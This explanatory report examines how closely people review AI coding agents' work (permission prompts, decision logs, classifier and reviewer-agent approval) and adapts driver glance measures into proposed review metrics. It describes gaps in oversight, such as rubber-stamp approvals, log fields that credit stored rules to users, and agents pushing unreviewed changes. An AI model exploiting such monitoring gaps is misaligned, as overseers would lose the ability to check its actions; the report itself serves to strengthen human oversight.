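# Measuring how closely people review AI agents' work: what driver glance research offers

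## What people are asked to review when an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools. Each tool call is one action, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page, and the agent uses the result, called the tool output, to choose its next step. Coding agents work on software, and two widely used ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Users remain responsible for what the agent produces, and they can approve or refuse a command before it runs, read the changed code, or inspect the finished result. It is hard to tell whether they actually check, because the software records that someone chose "yes", and a person can do that without reading anything. Measuring how closely people review agents' work therefore requires something besides the approval itself.

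### From instruction to merged code

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug that logs customers out of a web shop too early, and wants to be consulted at every step. The developer can begin in plan mode, in which the agent reads files and writes a plan without changing the source code. The screen then shows the plan and a menu. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but review each edit individually, or tell the agent to keep planning. One keyboard shortcut opens the plan in a text editor for rewriting, and another approves it immediately. Either kind of approval changes the session's mode, and the log can include the time of the change and the old and new modes.

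When Claude Code needs permission to run a command, it stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse one tool call before it runs. In the toolkit that Anthropic offers for building on the same agent, the request contains the tool's name and its input (for a command, the text of the command), and the agent stays paused indefinitely until someone answers. The developer can approve once, approve and stop similar prompts in future, refuse, or dismiss the prompt. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single instruction to refactor an authentication module can set off dozens of these prompts.

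The prompt does not always show what the developer needs to see. Suppose the agent has written a script to clear out old sessions and asks for permission to run it. The screen may show only the command `python clear_sessions.py`, and the developer would have to open the file to see what the script will delete. The file is then the review target, meaning the material a person would have to inspect to judge the agent's action. It is at least one step away from the screen where the developer decides.

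When the developer answers a permission prompt, Claude Code can export a decision event to the organisation's own monitoring system. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the event contains the time, the tool, an identifier for the call, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. The source field shows whether the developer said yes, said no or dismissed the prompt, or whether a stored rule or script made the decision without a person. An optional setting adds the text of the command. A separate tracing feature, in beta and off by default, records how long each call waited for permission. Codex logs less, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its event shows whether the call was approved or denied and whether the answer came from the configuration or the user. This export is off by default.

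Once the command runs, its output, such as test results, error messages or warnings, appears in the terminal. The agent continues whether or not the developer reads it. Claude Code logs whether the tool succeeded, how long it ran and how many bytes it returned, and can also store much of the output. The logged event has no field for whether anyone opened the output or scrolled through it.

Code changes appear as a diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from a file. In Manual mode, a developer sees the edits one at a time and accepts or rejects each, and Claude Code counts these decisions by tool and programming language. Another mode accepts edits automatically, for developers who would rather review them together afterwards in an editor or with the `git diff` command. This later review may be far more careful than reviewing each edit separately, but it produces no accept or reject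 decision for Claude Code to count.

Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes to be reviewed before anyone merges them into the shared code. The reviewer, often a colleague who did not see the session, gets the combined diff, a description and usually the results of automated tests. Claude Code counts the pull requests it creates. After that, the hosting site, such as GitHub, records the reviewer's name, the verdict and the time.

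### Who answers the prompts now

Few Claude Code sessions now have to run this way. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an optional preview of a mode in which a model answers most permission prompts for the developer. On August 14 the company began making it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. In late October it set out to extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. By November the guide to permission modes listed auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider, although administrators can turn it off and individuals can choose another mode. The company's stated reason was that people had stopped reading the prompts, since they approved 97% of them but rejected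 39% of plans.

The model that answers is a classifier, a second language model that only decides whether a proposed action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions with more potential for harm go through it. The classifier sees the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool outputs, so a persuasive excuse from the agent or a hostile web page cannot sway it directly. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about anything the first flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts go back to the developer. A few prompts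 always go to the developer, including any that the developer has written a rule to require.

Codex runs in a sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces. The agent can edit files and run commands freely inside it, and needs approval only for actions that would cross the boundary. Those requests go to the user by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option, which the user or organisation can switch on, that sends them to a separate reviewer agent instead. The reviewer agent sees tool outputs as well as messages and can look up missing context. The paper gives illustrative figures from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer agent approved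 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The ratios depend on the task and the configuration, but with three decisions left to a person instead of 720, a measure based on permission prompts would have very little data, and those three decisions are unlikely to be typical.

The change has made some recent descriptions of the field out of date. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and wrote that none relied on a model alone to determine whether an action was safe. But in Claude Code's current default mode, a shell command that no stored rule covers may run on the classifier's approval alone.

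People are mainly left to review the plan at the start and the code at the end. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose engineers receive finished pull requests, and research agents at the vehicle company Nuro that work through the night and return finished pull requests by morning. Anthropic also reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may arise because heavy users, who have the most to gain from auto mode, are more likely to adopt it. But if the figure is even roughly right, reviewers have more finished code to check and have watched less of it being written.

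The diff also matters more than it used to. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from the classifier partly because developers can review them through version control, the system that stores successive states of the code. That argument is reasonable only if someone reads the diff. OpenAI's sandbox also allows similar edits, and the company advises users to treat Codex's suggestions like any other pull request and review the diffs. But changes can reach a repository's main branch without a pull request. In auto mode, Anthropic's default rules let the agent push straight to that branch unless the repository's protections or the developer's rules prevent it. The same defaults block the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, though a hasty approval presumably satisfies that condition too.

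AI agents can also review pull requests. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that Codex can read the diff and post a standard GitHub review, and a later guide, OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, covers reviews that start automatically. A pull request can therefore have a review even if no colleague has looked at it.

People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review, which is one reason to measure the two separately. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The exact share is only a rough guide, because the answers were self-reported and the researchers recruited the sample through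 social media, referrals and a paid panel. The gap is plausible, though, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without anything showing up in the diff.

### Displayed, looked at, understood

In the web shop example, the agent's fix might also remove a line that rejected expired login tokens. The diff includes the removal, about two hundred lines down. The software displays that line only if the developer scrolls far enough to bring it into view. The developer has looked at it if their eyes rested there long enough to take it in, and has understood it, for the purposes of review, if they noticed that expired tokens would now work.

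These are easily confused. A company may say that a person "reviewed" a change when it knows only that a page containing the change was open. Exposure means that material was on the screen, or under the reader's estimated gaze, whether or not the reader understood it. Wu and colleagues cite research on permission prompts in which displaying a request did not ensure that users understood it. Code is harder to understand, and they also cite a study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. A developer can read every word of the removed line without knowing that another part of the shop relied on it.

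People can also understand an agent's work without reading it at the moment of approval. A developer who watched the agent write `clear_sessions.py` may have good reason to approve the command at once. A failing test can expose a fault in code that nobody has read. A measure based on looking can therefore miss competent review, as well as make careless review seem careful.

An approval record contains none of the three. A developer who traced the script through every file it touches and one who pressed the key while reading email leave the same entry: a time, a tool, "accept", and a source field showing a one-time yes. The second developer gave a rubber-stamp approval, meaning one given without inspecting the review target enough to notice a reason to refuse, but no field in the decision event marks it as one. The source field can also mislead, because in sessions that run through Anthropic's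 developer toolkit, later calls that match a saved permission can carry the same label as the original human choice. An entry credited to the user may therefore reflect no new decision. Waiting times help a little, but a developer who took a minute to approve may have been reading or away from the desk. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington site that analyses traces of coding agents, estimates human waiting from timestamps, and its estimate combines thinking and reading in a single interval.

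Driving is an obvious place to look for a better measure of attention. A person in a car that steers and brakes for itself also supervises a machine that is usually right, and long stretches without trouble give them little reason to keep watching. A hand on the wheel, like a key pressed at a prompt, shows that someone is there but little about where their attention is. People who are busy, such as drivers using a phone, monitor automation less closely, and Wu and colleagues apply this finding to coding agents. Driving researchers, however, have been able to record where people look and for how long, and to compare those measures with crashes. For the user of an agent, the review target takes the place of the road, but it may be scattered over several windows and files, some of which the user never opens.

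## How driver glance measures work and what they predict

Glance researchers turn a recording of a driver's face into a list of where the driver looked and for how long. They compare lists from the moments before crashes with lists from ordinary driving. Eye trackers were hard to obtain until the 1970s, and according to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), some earlier experimenters restricted what drivers could see instead. They put wooden planks in front of the windscreen, or gave drivers a helmet with a translucent shield that dropped over the eyes. These methods controlled the view but didn't record where drivers chose to look.

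### From video to a list of glances

In the simplest method, a camera records the driver's face, and a person called a coder watches the video and labels where the driver is looking at each moment, such as the road ahead, the left mirror, the phone or the radio. An unbroken run of one label is a glance. If the video has ten frames a second and the driver's eyes stay on the phone for 14 frames, the glance lasts 1.4 seconds.

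The choice of labels changes the measured glance durations. Suppose a driver looks from the phone to the radio and then back at the road. A coder with separate labels for phone and radio records two glances, while a coder who only separates the road from everything else records one longer glance. The coarser scheme makes sense for crash risk, since a driver looking at the radio sees no more of the car ahead than one looking at a phone.

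Software can also do the labelling. In *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring* (Miller, Herbers and colleagues, 2022), the cars had an infrared camera on the steering column and infrared lamps to keep the driver's face visible. The software estimated where the driver was looking at least ten times a second. A Swedish field study, which Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher describe in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, used two cameras that sampled gaze 42 times a second. To get good tracking, the researchers looked for drivers without glasses, beards or heavy mascara, which suggests the method was fragile at the time.

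Cheaper ways of measuring glances can be too unreliable to use. SHRP 2, the largest naturalistic driving study of its day, recorded ordinary people driving instrumented cars in daily life. In an early phase, its analysts checked whether a tracker that followed the driver's head could replace human coders, whose work they considered highly reliable. The National Academies' *Initial Analyses from the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study* (2013) advised against it because the tracker often lost the head and was often wrong even when it did not. The analysts had only 13 events, but the later crash analysis needed to locate glances to within a fraction of a second, and a tracker with frequent gaps could not have done that.

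### What the measures count

Three common measures are calculated from the list of glances. Single glance duration is the length of one unbroken look away from the road. The share of long glances is the fraction of glances longer than a limit, usually two seconds. Total eyes-off-road time is the sum of the glance durations over a task, such as entering an address, or over a fixed window of a few seconds. If a driver enters an address with four glances of 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.0 seconds, the longest glance is 2.5 seconds, the share of long glances is 25% and the total eyes-off-road time is 6 seconds.

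Percent road centre is the percentage of a driver's fixations that fall within 8 degrees (sometimes 10) of the driver's most frequent gaze angle. Fixations are the pauses between the eye's rapid jumps, called saccades, when it rests long enough to take in what is there. In ordinary driving on real roads, percent road centre is about 70 to 80%. It drops when drivers do a visual task, such as reading a screen, and rises when they do one that occupies the mind but not the eyes, such as listening to something.

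Attentive drivers also check mirrors and side roads, so a high score can be a bad sign. Kircher and colleagues describe an algorithm by the Swedish researcher Trent Victor that treats a score below 58% over one minute as visual distraction, and a score above 92% as a sign that the driver is staring ahead while thinking about something else. Published scores are not fully comparable, because some researchers count raw gaze samples instead of fixations, which typically raises the score by about eight points, and because the time windows range from four seconds to a minute.

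### The US limits of 2 and 12 seconds

In 2013, the US road safety agency used glance measures to judge which tasks a driver should be able to do on a car's built-in screen. The guidelines that NHTSA (2013) issued are voluntary. They advise carmakers to lock a task while the car is moving unless it meets three criteria, each of which at least 21 of 24 test drivers must satisfy:

- No more than 15% of the driver's glances away from the road ahead, rounded up, last longer than 2 seconds.
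- The driver's glances away from the road ahead average 2 seconds or less.
- The driver's glances away from the road ahead add up to 12 seconds or less over the whole task.

Each criterion catches a different problem. Suppose a driver sets a destination with seven glances of 1.2 seconds and one of 2.6 seconds. One long glance in eight is within the allowance, the average is about 1.4 seconds, and the total is 11 seconds, so the driver meets all three criteria. If the driver instead takes seven glances of 1.8 seconds, none is long, but the total is 12.6 seconds, which fails the third criterion, total glance time.

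The test uses a simulator and 24 drivers, six from each of four age bands, with equal numbers of men and women. None has used the device before, and they practise until they feel comfortable. Each then follows a car travelling at a steady 50 miles an hour, about 70 metres ahead on a straight four-lane road, and does the task once while an eye tracker or a video camera records the glances. NHTSA asks testers who use an eye tracker to check it against human coding of short stretches of video. If testers use human coders instead, NHTSA asks them to have several coders code the same stretch. If a driver makes an error in the task, the testers set that driver's data aside and recruit a replacement.

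An alternative test does not record gaze. Each of 24 participants does the task five times without driving, wearing goggles that alternate between clear and opaque every 1.5 seconds. The task passes if, for at least 21 of them, the total clear time averages 12 seconds or less per attempt. This measures how much looking the task requires, regardless of how much a particular driver chooses to look.

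NHTSA preferred glances to measures such as lane keeping because it considered only glances to have an established link to crash risk. The 12-second limit has less support. NHTSA based it on the benchmark that no task should distract a driver more than tuning a radio by hand, which is a judgement about what society already accepts. Some commenters on the draft objected that NHTSA had not shown longer tasks to be less safe.

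### Comparing glances before crashes with ordinary driving

SHRP 2 let researchers test the measures. It covered 3,147 US drivers, 5.4 million trips and more than 80 million kilometres, according to *How does glance behavior influence crash and injury risk?* (Bärgman, Lisovskaja and colleagues, 2015). The glance researchers selected 46 crashes and 211 near-crashes from these trips in which the driver hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle in front. A near-crash is an event in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits.

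Drivers look away all the time, so finding that many did so before a crash would prove little without knowing how often the same drivers did so when nothing went wrong. The researchers matched each crash or near-crash with a baseline, a stretch of uneventful driving by the same driver on the same trip. The baseline also had a vehicle ahead and similar speed, traffic, weather, light and distance from junctions. If drivers use their phones more in heavy traffic, for example, matching for traffic avoids blaming phone use for the effects of the traffic. Matching cannot rule out every other difference between the two moments.

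The researchers expressed the result as an odds ratio. Suppose that in 40 crashes, 20 drivers looked away for a long time and 20 did not look away at all, so the odds of a long look away were 1 to 1. If the numbers in 60 ordinary stretches of driving were 20 and 40, the odds there were 1 to 2. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, which is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and because crashes are rare, a ratio of 2 means roughly double the risk of a crash.

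With matched baselines, the calculation pairs each crash with its baseline. If the driver looked away for a long time in both, that pair gives no information about whether looking away matters. In the simplest case, the odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the crash had a long look away, divided by the number in which only the baseline did. For example, 21 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second would give a ratio of 2.1. Ignoring the pairing tends to make the association look weaker than it is.

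The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) compared drivers by how long they looked away from the path ahead in a six-second window, from five seconds before the trouble began to one second after. The trouble nearly always began when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead came on. Drivers who looked away for more than two seconds in total had 2.1 times the odds of a crash and 1.9 times the odds of a near-crash, compared with drivers who never looked away. Those who looked away for less than two seconds in total showed no statistically significant increase.

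The result agrees with an earlier one from a separate set of drivers. The 100-Car study, a smaller American project, found an odds ratio of 1.6 for the same measure with matched baselines. Its 95% confidence interval was 1.3 to 2.0, compared with 1.2 to 3.6 for SHRP 2. With randomly chosen baselines, the two studies gave odds ratios of 2.1 and 2.0.

But the result supports a two-second rule less strongly than people sometimes suppose. It concerns the total time drivers looked away from the path within six seconds, which may consist of several short glances, whereas the US guidelines also apply a two-second limit to single glances. The analysts also had few crashes and divided them among several duration bands, so the lack of a significant increase in risk below two seconds does not show that looking away for less time is safe. Ordinary driving is also close to the limit. In the matched baselines,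 drivers had their eyes on the road about 79% of the time, so they looked elsewhere for about 1.3 of every six seconds on average.

### Why the timing of a glance matters

The analysts also measured the share of shorter time windows that drivers spent looking away. The odds ratio for crashes was 9.3 for the two seconds centred on the moment the vehicle ahead braked, and 8.2 for the two seconds before that window. Looking away in the two seconds before those was not significantly associated with crashes.

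These figures are on a different scale from the 2.1. The odds ratio of 9.3 compares a driver who looked away for the whole two seconds with one who did not look away at all. In the statistical model, looking away for half of that window gives an odds ratio of about 3, the square root of 9.3. The same analysis gave 13.2 for looking away for the full six seconds compared with not at all, which is equivalent to about 1.5 for each second. A second of looking away close to the braking therefore does seem to matter much more than an average second, although with 46 crashes all these estimates are rough. For near-crashes, the odds ratio around the braking was 3.7, and the analysts warned against reading much into the difference between 3.7 and 9.3.

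The reason is probably that a driver who is looking away when the car in front brakes will respond only after looking back, so the danger depends on how much of the glance is left. Suppose a task takes six seconds of looking, and a driver can do it in three 2-second glances or six 1-second glances. If the car in front brakes at a random moment, the driver is equally likely to be looking away in either case. When that happens, half of the glance remains on average, so the driver looks back one second late with 2-second glances and half a second late with 1-second glances. At 50 miles an hour, a car travels about 11 metres in that extra half-second.

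Bärgman and colleagues built a simulation on this idea. They took 37 of the crashes and 186 of the near-crashes, kept the real movements of the vehicle in front, and removed the driver's actual braking. They then assumed that the conflict began at a random point in the driver's glance pattern, that the driver reacted 0.4 seconds after looking back, and that the car braked hard. The probability of a crash in each event is

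crash risk = ∫ C(t) · h(t) dt

where h(t) describes how likely the driver is to begin braking at time t, and C(t) is 1 if braking at that time is too late and 0 if it is not. Changing the glance pattern changes h(t), so the researchers could replay one event with normal driving, with radio tuning, or with radio tuning from which they had cut every glance of two seconds or more. The method lets designers compare tasks without waiting for crashes. Its estimates are only as good as the assumption that glances are random with respect to the conflict, and the paper itself cites evidence that drivers rarely begin to look away when they are closing on the car ahead.

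If this explanation is right, the length of the current glance should predict crashes better than a total of recent glances. Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan (2012), in *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?*, tested this with the 100-Car data. They compared 24 algorithms that used different combinations of the current glance's duration, the history of recent glances away from the road, and the location of the glance. Algorithms that used the current glance's duration predicted crashes and near-crashes better than those that used the history. Weighting the glance by its location, or raising its duration to the power of 1.5 so that long glances counted for more, made little difference. History and location predicted risk on their own, but they added little to predictions that already used the current glance's duration.

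### AttenD, a buffer that drains and refills

A warning system in a car has to decide in real time, and it may need to notice a driver who looks back and forth between a phone and the road without ever taking one long look. AttenD, an algorithm that Kircher and colleagues tested in their field study, does this with a buffer, a running number that represents how up to date the driver's view of the road is. It works as follows:

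1. The buffer starts full, at 2 seconds.
2. While the driver looks away from the area that matters for driving (roughly, the view through the windows within a wide forward cone), the buffer drains.
3. If the driver looks at a mirror or the speedometer, the buffer waits 1 second before it starts to drain, since those glances are part of driving.
4. When the driver looks back at the road, the buffer waits 0.1 seconds, which allows for refocusing, and then refills up to the maximum of 2 seconds.
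5. If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted. It gives a warning only if the car is going faster than 50 km/h and the driver is not braking, indicating or steering sharply.

Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 1.2 seconds, at the road for 0.5 seconds, and at the phone again for 1.3 seconds. The calculation below assumes that the buffer drains and refills at one second per second.

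| Time (seconds) | What the driver does | Buffer at start | Buffer at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 | Looks at the phone | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 to 1.3 | Looks at the road, refill delayed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 to 1.7 | Looks at the road, buffer refills | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 to 2.9 | Looks at the phone | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2.9 to 3.0 | Still looks at the phone | 0 | 0 |

The buffer is empty after 2.9 seconds, but a 2-second limit on single glances would miss the episode because neither glance lasted that long. Total eyes-off-road time would be 2.5 seconds, above the level at which SHRP 2 found a higher risk. Percent road centre over a full minute would hardly change, because 2.5 seconds is only about 4% of a minute. If the driver had spent the last 1.3 seconds looking at a mirror instead of the phone, the buffer would have fallen only from 1.2 to 0.9.

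In the field study, seven people drove a test car for about ten days while the system logged warnings silently, and then for three weeks in which the seat vibrated when the buffer ran out. Percent road centre was about 70% when AttenD classed the drivers as fully attentive, fell to about 40% ten seconds before a warning, and was lowest around the time of the warning. The two measures evidently respond to the same behaviour. However, both use the same gaze recordings, so their agreement does not show that either predicts crashes, and Kircher and colleagues decline to treat either as the true measure of distraction. The vibration had no visible effect on where drivers looked afterwards. Liang and colleagues' result also gives some reason to doubt that counting earlier glances, as the buffer does, improves crash prediction much, though it may still help identify drivers who are busy with a phone.

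### Necessary glances, speed and traffic

Good drivers often need to look away from the road ahead, and the mirror rule in AttenD only partly allows for this. Miller and colleagues found that an early version of their algorithm classed some drivers as inattentive when they were turning at a junction or checking the next lane. Speed helped them distinguish these drivers from inattentive ones, because a driver moving slowly through a junction looks around more than one on a motorway.

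To provide an independent standard for judging the algorithms, two researchers watched ten-second clips and rated each driver's distraction on a four-point scale. They agreed on 91% of a set of 100 clips, and the average time drivers spent looking off the road rose with the rating. The written definitions of the ratings mention long glances off the road, so the raters were partly scoring what the algorithms measured, which makes the second result less informative.

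Drivers also adjust to the situation. In an experiment in which drivers could black out their own view for a second or two at a time, *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios* found that they spent more of the time without vision in undemanding traffic. Measuring only the duration of a two-second look away would not distinguish an empty straight road from a crowded street, though the risk is probably very different.

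A later version of AttenD, described in *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*, is meant to address this. AttenD2.0 gives each thing the driver ought to check its own buffer. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* explains that the road ahead and the mirrors always have buffers, while others are added when the situation calls for them, such as at a motorway slip road. A buffer's drain rate can also change, so the speedometer needs fewer checks at low speed. The driver counts as inattentive if any buffer runs out. The system therefore needs information about the car's surroundings and what a competent driver would look at there. Anyone adapting the idea to AI agents would similarly have to know which files a reviewer needs to read for each action.

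### The thresholds now in force in Europe

European law now requires a simpler version. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced that all new cars and vans in the EU must include a distraction warning from 7 July 2026. The rule had already applied to new vehicle types for two years. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) require the car to warn a driver whose gaze has stayed in a defined low area for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. Manufacturers may allow another 1.5 seconds when something about the driver, the car or the surroundings interferes with the system.

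The low area is roughly anything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, such as a phone in the lap, the passenger's footwell or a low centre console. It excludes the windows and a 10-degree margin around them, so a driver can stare at a shop front for five seconds without exceeding any limit. A blink or a brief flick of the eyes does not reset the timer. The driver can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the vehicle is started.

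These limits are much looser than two seconds. In 3.5 seconds, a car covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. One likely reason for the loose limits is that the regulation also tells manufacturers to minimise false alarms, and drivers who hear too many may ignore the system or turn it off. The rule also doesn't add up glances over time, so a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for 1 second may never get a warning unless the manufacturer has added a stricter limit. The car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP has used a definition of distraction that would include this driver. *Designing an Experimental Platform to Assess Ergonomic Factors and Distraction Index* gives it as one glance away from the road of at least 3 seconds, or more than 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds.

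The approach is spreading beyond the EU. In 2026 the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards voted 35 to 0 to adopt a regulation modelled on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

### When the car steers and brakes for itself

Systems that do part of the driving by combining automatic cruise control with lane keeping tend to increase drivers' total eyes-off-road time, according to Miller and colleagues. They cite a 2019 report by Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich for the AAA, the American motoring association, but don't give the size of the effect. Some of any increase may come from road conditions, since people are more likely to switch these systems on when driving is easy.

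Longer glances are also harder to interpret in cars that can steer themselves. The SHRP 2 crashes happened when few cars could do this. A look away that would have been dangerous then may be harmless now if the car brakes on its own, or more dangerous if the car fails in a way the driver doesn't expect. We can't tell from the published odds ratios which is more common.

Regulators have responded by requiring drivers to watch the road while using the system. Under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, if a driver keeps looking away, the car must first ask them to look at the road, then repeat the request more forcefully within 3 seconds, with a sound or a vibration. At most 5 seconds after that, it must tell the driver to take control. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start the procedure for an unavailable driver within 10 seconds of the more forceful request. In *UN endorsement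 of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects to newer rules that would allow hands-off driving on motorways, including overtaking without the driver's confirmation, while the car checks that the driver is looking ahead.

A driver can pass that kind of check moments before crashing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people drove on a test track in cars that steered and braked very reliably but that the drivers had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

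The Volvo Cars researchers concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act, presumably because the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour and they expected it to deal with the obstacle. The experimenters staged the conflict and chose automation that would encourage trust, so the 28% does not estimate how often this happens on the road. But these drivers would have scored as attentive on every measure described above in their last seconds before the collision.

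## Which glance measures carry over to agent use

Four of the driving measures have usable counterparts for AI agents, though most work better when they count actions instead of seconds. The counterparts below are proposals, and nobody has tested whether they predict missed errors. They also share the limit that Volvo's test-track experiment revealed, because a user can look straight at a faulty action and still let it through.

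### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have applied off-road glance measures to people supervising software agents. The closest is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions while smart glasses recorded their gaze. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automated checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

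Eye movements were a poor guide to who fixed the defects. Participants averaged 147 fixations a minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they didn't, but the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. Time on task was a better guide, at 10.8 minutes for fixed defects and 5.8 for missed ones, although some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself. These gaze measures describe how often and how far the eyes moved, not what people were looking at, and a driving study that counted eye movements without recording whether drivers were facing the road might also have found little.

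Two other projects record what people have in view. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) divided screen recordings of ten developers into 14 activities, including monitoring the agent as it worked and reviewing its output, and calculated the share of time each took. This share resembles total eyes-off-road time, but it doesn't show how many of the agent's actions the developer didn't see. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a webcam to estimate which lines of code and which parts of an agent's conversation a developer looked at, and for how long. The tool could supply the raw data for the measures below, but its creators have not yet evaluated its accuracy for single lines during natural reading or published results from participants.

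Gaze allocation is more familiar to researchers who study robots and drones. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) reports that 16 operators spent 32% of their gaze time on the arm's gripper when they steered by joystick, and 8% when a gaze-based system did more of the work. In the simulated aircraft missions of *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), the software withheld a visual cue if the operator was already looking at the right part of the map. The researchers knew where each kind of information would appear because both displays have a fixed layout, which an agent's user doesn't have.

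### Four proposed measures

A session has n actions, numbered from 1 to n. Action i takes effect at time eᵢ, when it changes something that the user can't simply discard. A command that deletes customer records takes effect when it runs, while an edit on a separate branch takes effect when someone merges it. Let uᵢ be 1 if the user has not viewed the review target by eᵢ, and 0 if they have.

**Away period.** An off-road glance becomes an unbroken period in which the user is not viewing the review target. It has a length in minutes and a number of actions:

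A = time of return − time of leaving
N = number of actions the agent takes between those two times

Leaving the agent's window doesn't necessarily start an away period. Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström found in *On the Difference between Necessary and Unnecessary Glances* that looking away from the road for driving purposes differs from looking away for other reasons. Similarly, a user who opens the changed file in an editor is still reviewing.

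**Unviewed share.** Total eyes-off-road time becomes the share of actions that the user never viewed before they took effect:

U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The share should come with n, because 6 unviewed actions out of 10 and 600 out of 1,000 both give 60%.

**Longest unviewed run.** The longest glance becomes the largest number of consecutive actions that the user did not view in time:

L = the length of the longest unbroken series of actions with uᵢ = 1

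**Action buffer.** AttenD's buffer becomes a count that starts at a capacity K and falls with each unviewed action. Each action has a weight wᵢ, which is 1 for an ordinary action and higher for one that the user can't undo:

B(t) = K − the sum of wᵢ over all actions taken but not yet viewed by time t, with a minimum of 0

AttenD's buffer refills when the driver looks back at the road, because the stretch they missed is already behind them. Actions that a user misses are still part of the agent's work, so watching new actions only stops the action buffer from falling. The user has to read what they missed to refill it. Software could pause the agent when the buffer reaches zero.

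### A session with 60 actions

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions in 30 minutes. The user watches from minute 0 to 3, from 12 to 14 and from 28 to 30. The agent takes 24 actions in those seven minutes, and the user views each one before it takes effect. The agent takes the other 36 actions in the two gaps when the user isn't watching.

| Gap | Length | Actions | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
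| Minutes 3 to 12 | 9 minutes | 30 | 3.3 |
| Minutes 14 to 28 | 14 minutes | 6 | 0.4 |

The 14-minute gap is longer, but the 9-minute gap is five times as bad when measured by unviewed actions. If the buffer had a capacity of 20 and the actions were evenly spaced within the gap, it would reach zero at minute 9. If one of the first few unviewed actions were irreversible and had a weight of 10, the buffer would reach zero soon after minute 6.

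The ranking depends on the weights. If one of the six actions in the 14-minute gap were irreversible, that gap would be worse for any weight above 25 on the irreversible action, because the other five actions add 5 and the 9-minute gap totals 30. Nobody has measured what that weight should be.

There is a precedent in driving research for counting events. In Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues (2016), *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited*, 97 people drove in a simulator, choosing their own speed and how long to drive without seeing the road. The distance they drove blind varied with the demands of the road, while the time varied less. The researchers' explanation is that a driver's uncertainty grows with the number of relevant events, not with time as such:

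uncertainty = events per metre × speed × time without vision

For an agent, actions per minute can replace events per metre multiplied by speed. A user who will tolerate ten unviewed actions can look away for 3 minutes at the pace of the 9-minute gap, or for 23 minutes at the pace of the 14-minute gap. But the experiment measured what drivers felt comfortable with, which may not be safe. The drivers could also slow down before they stopped looking, whereas an agent works at its own pace unless the user pauses it.

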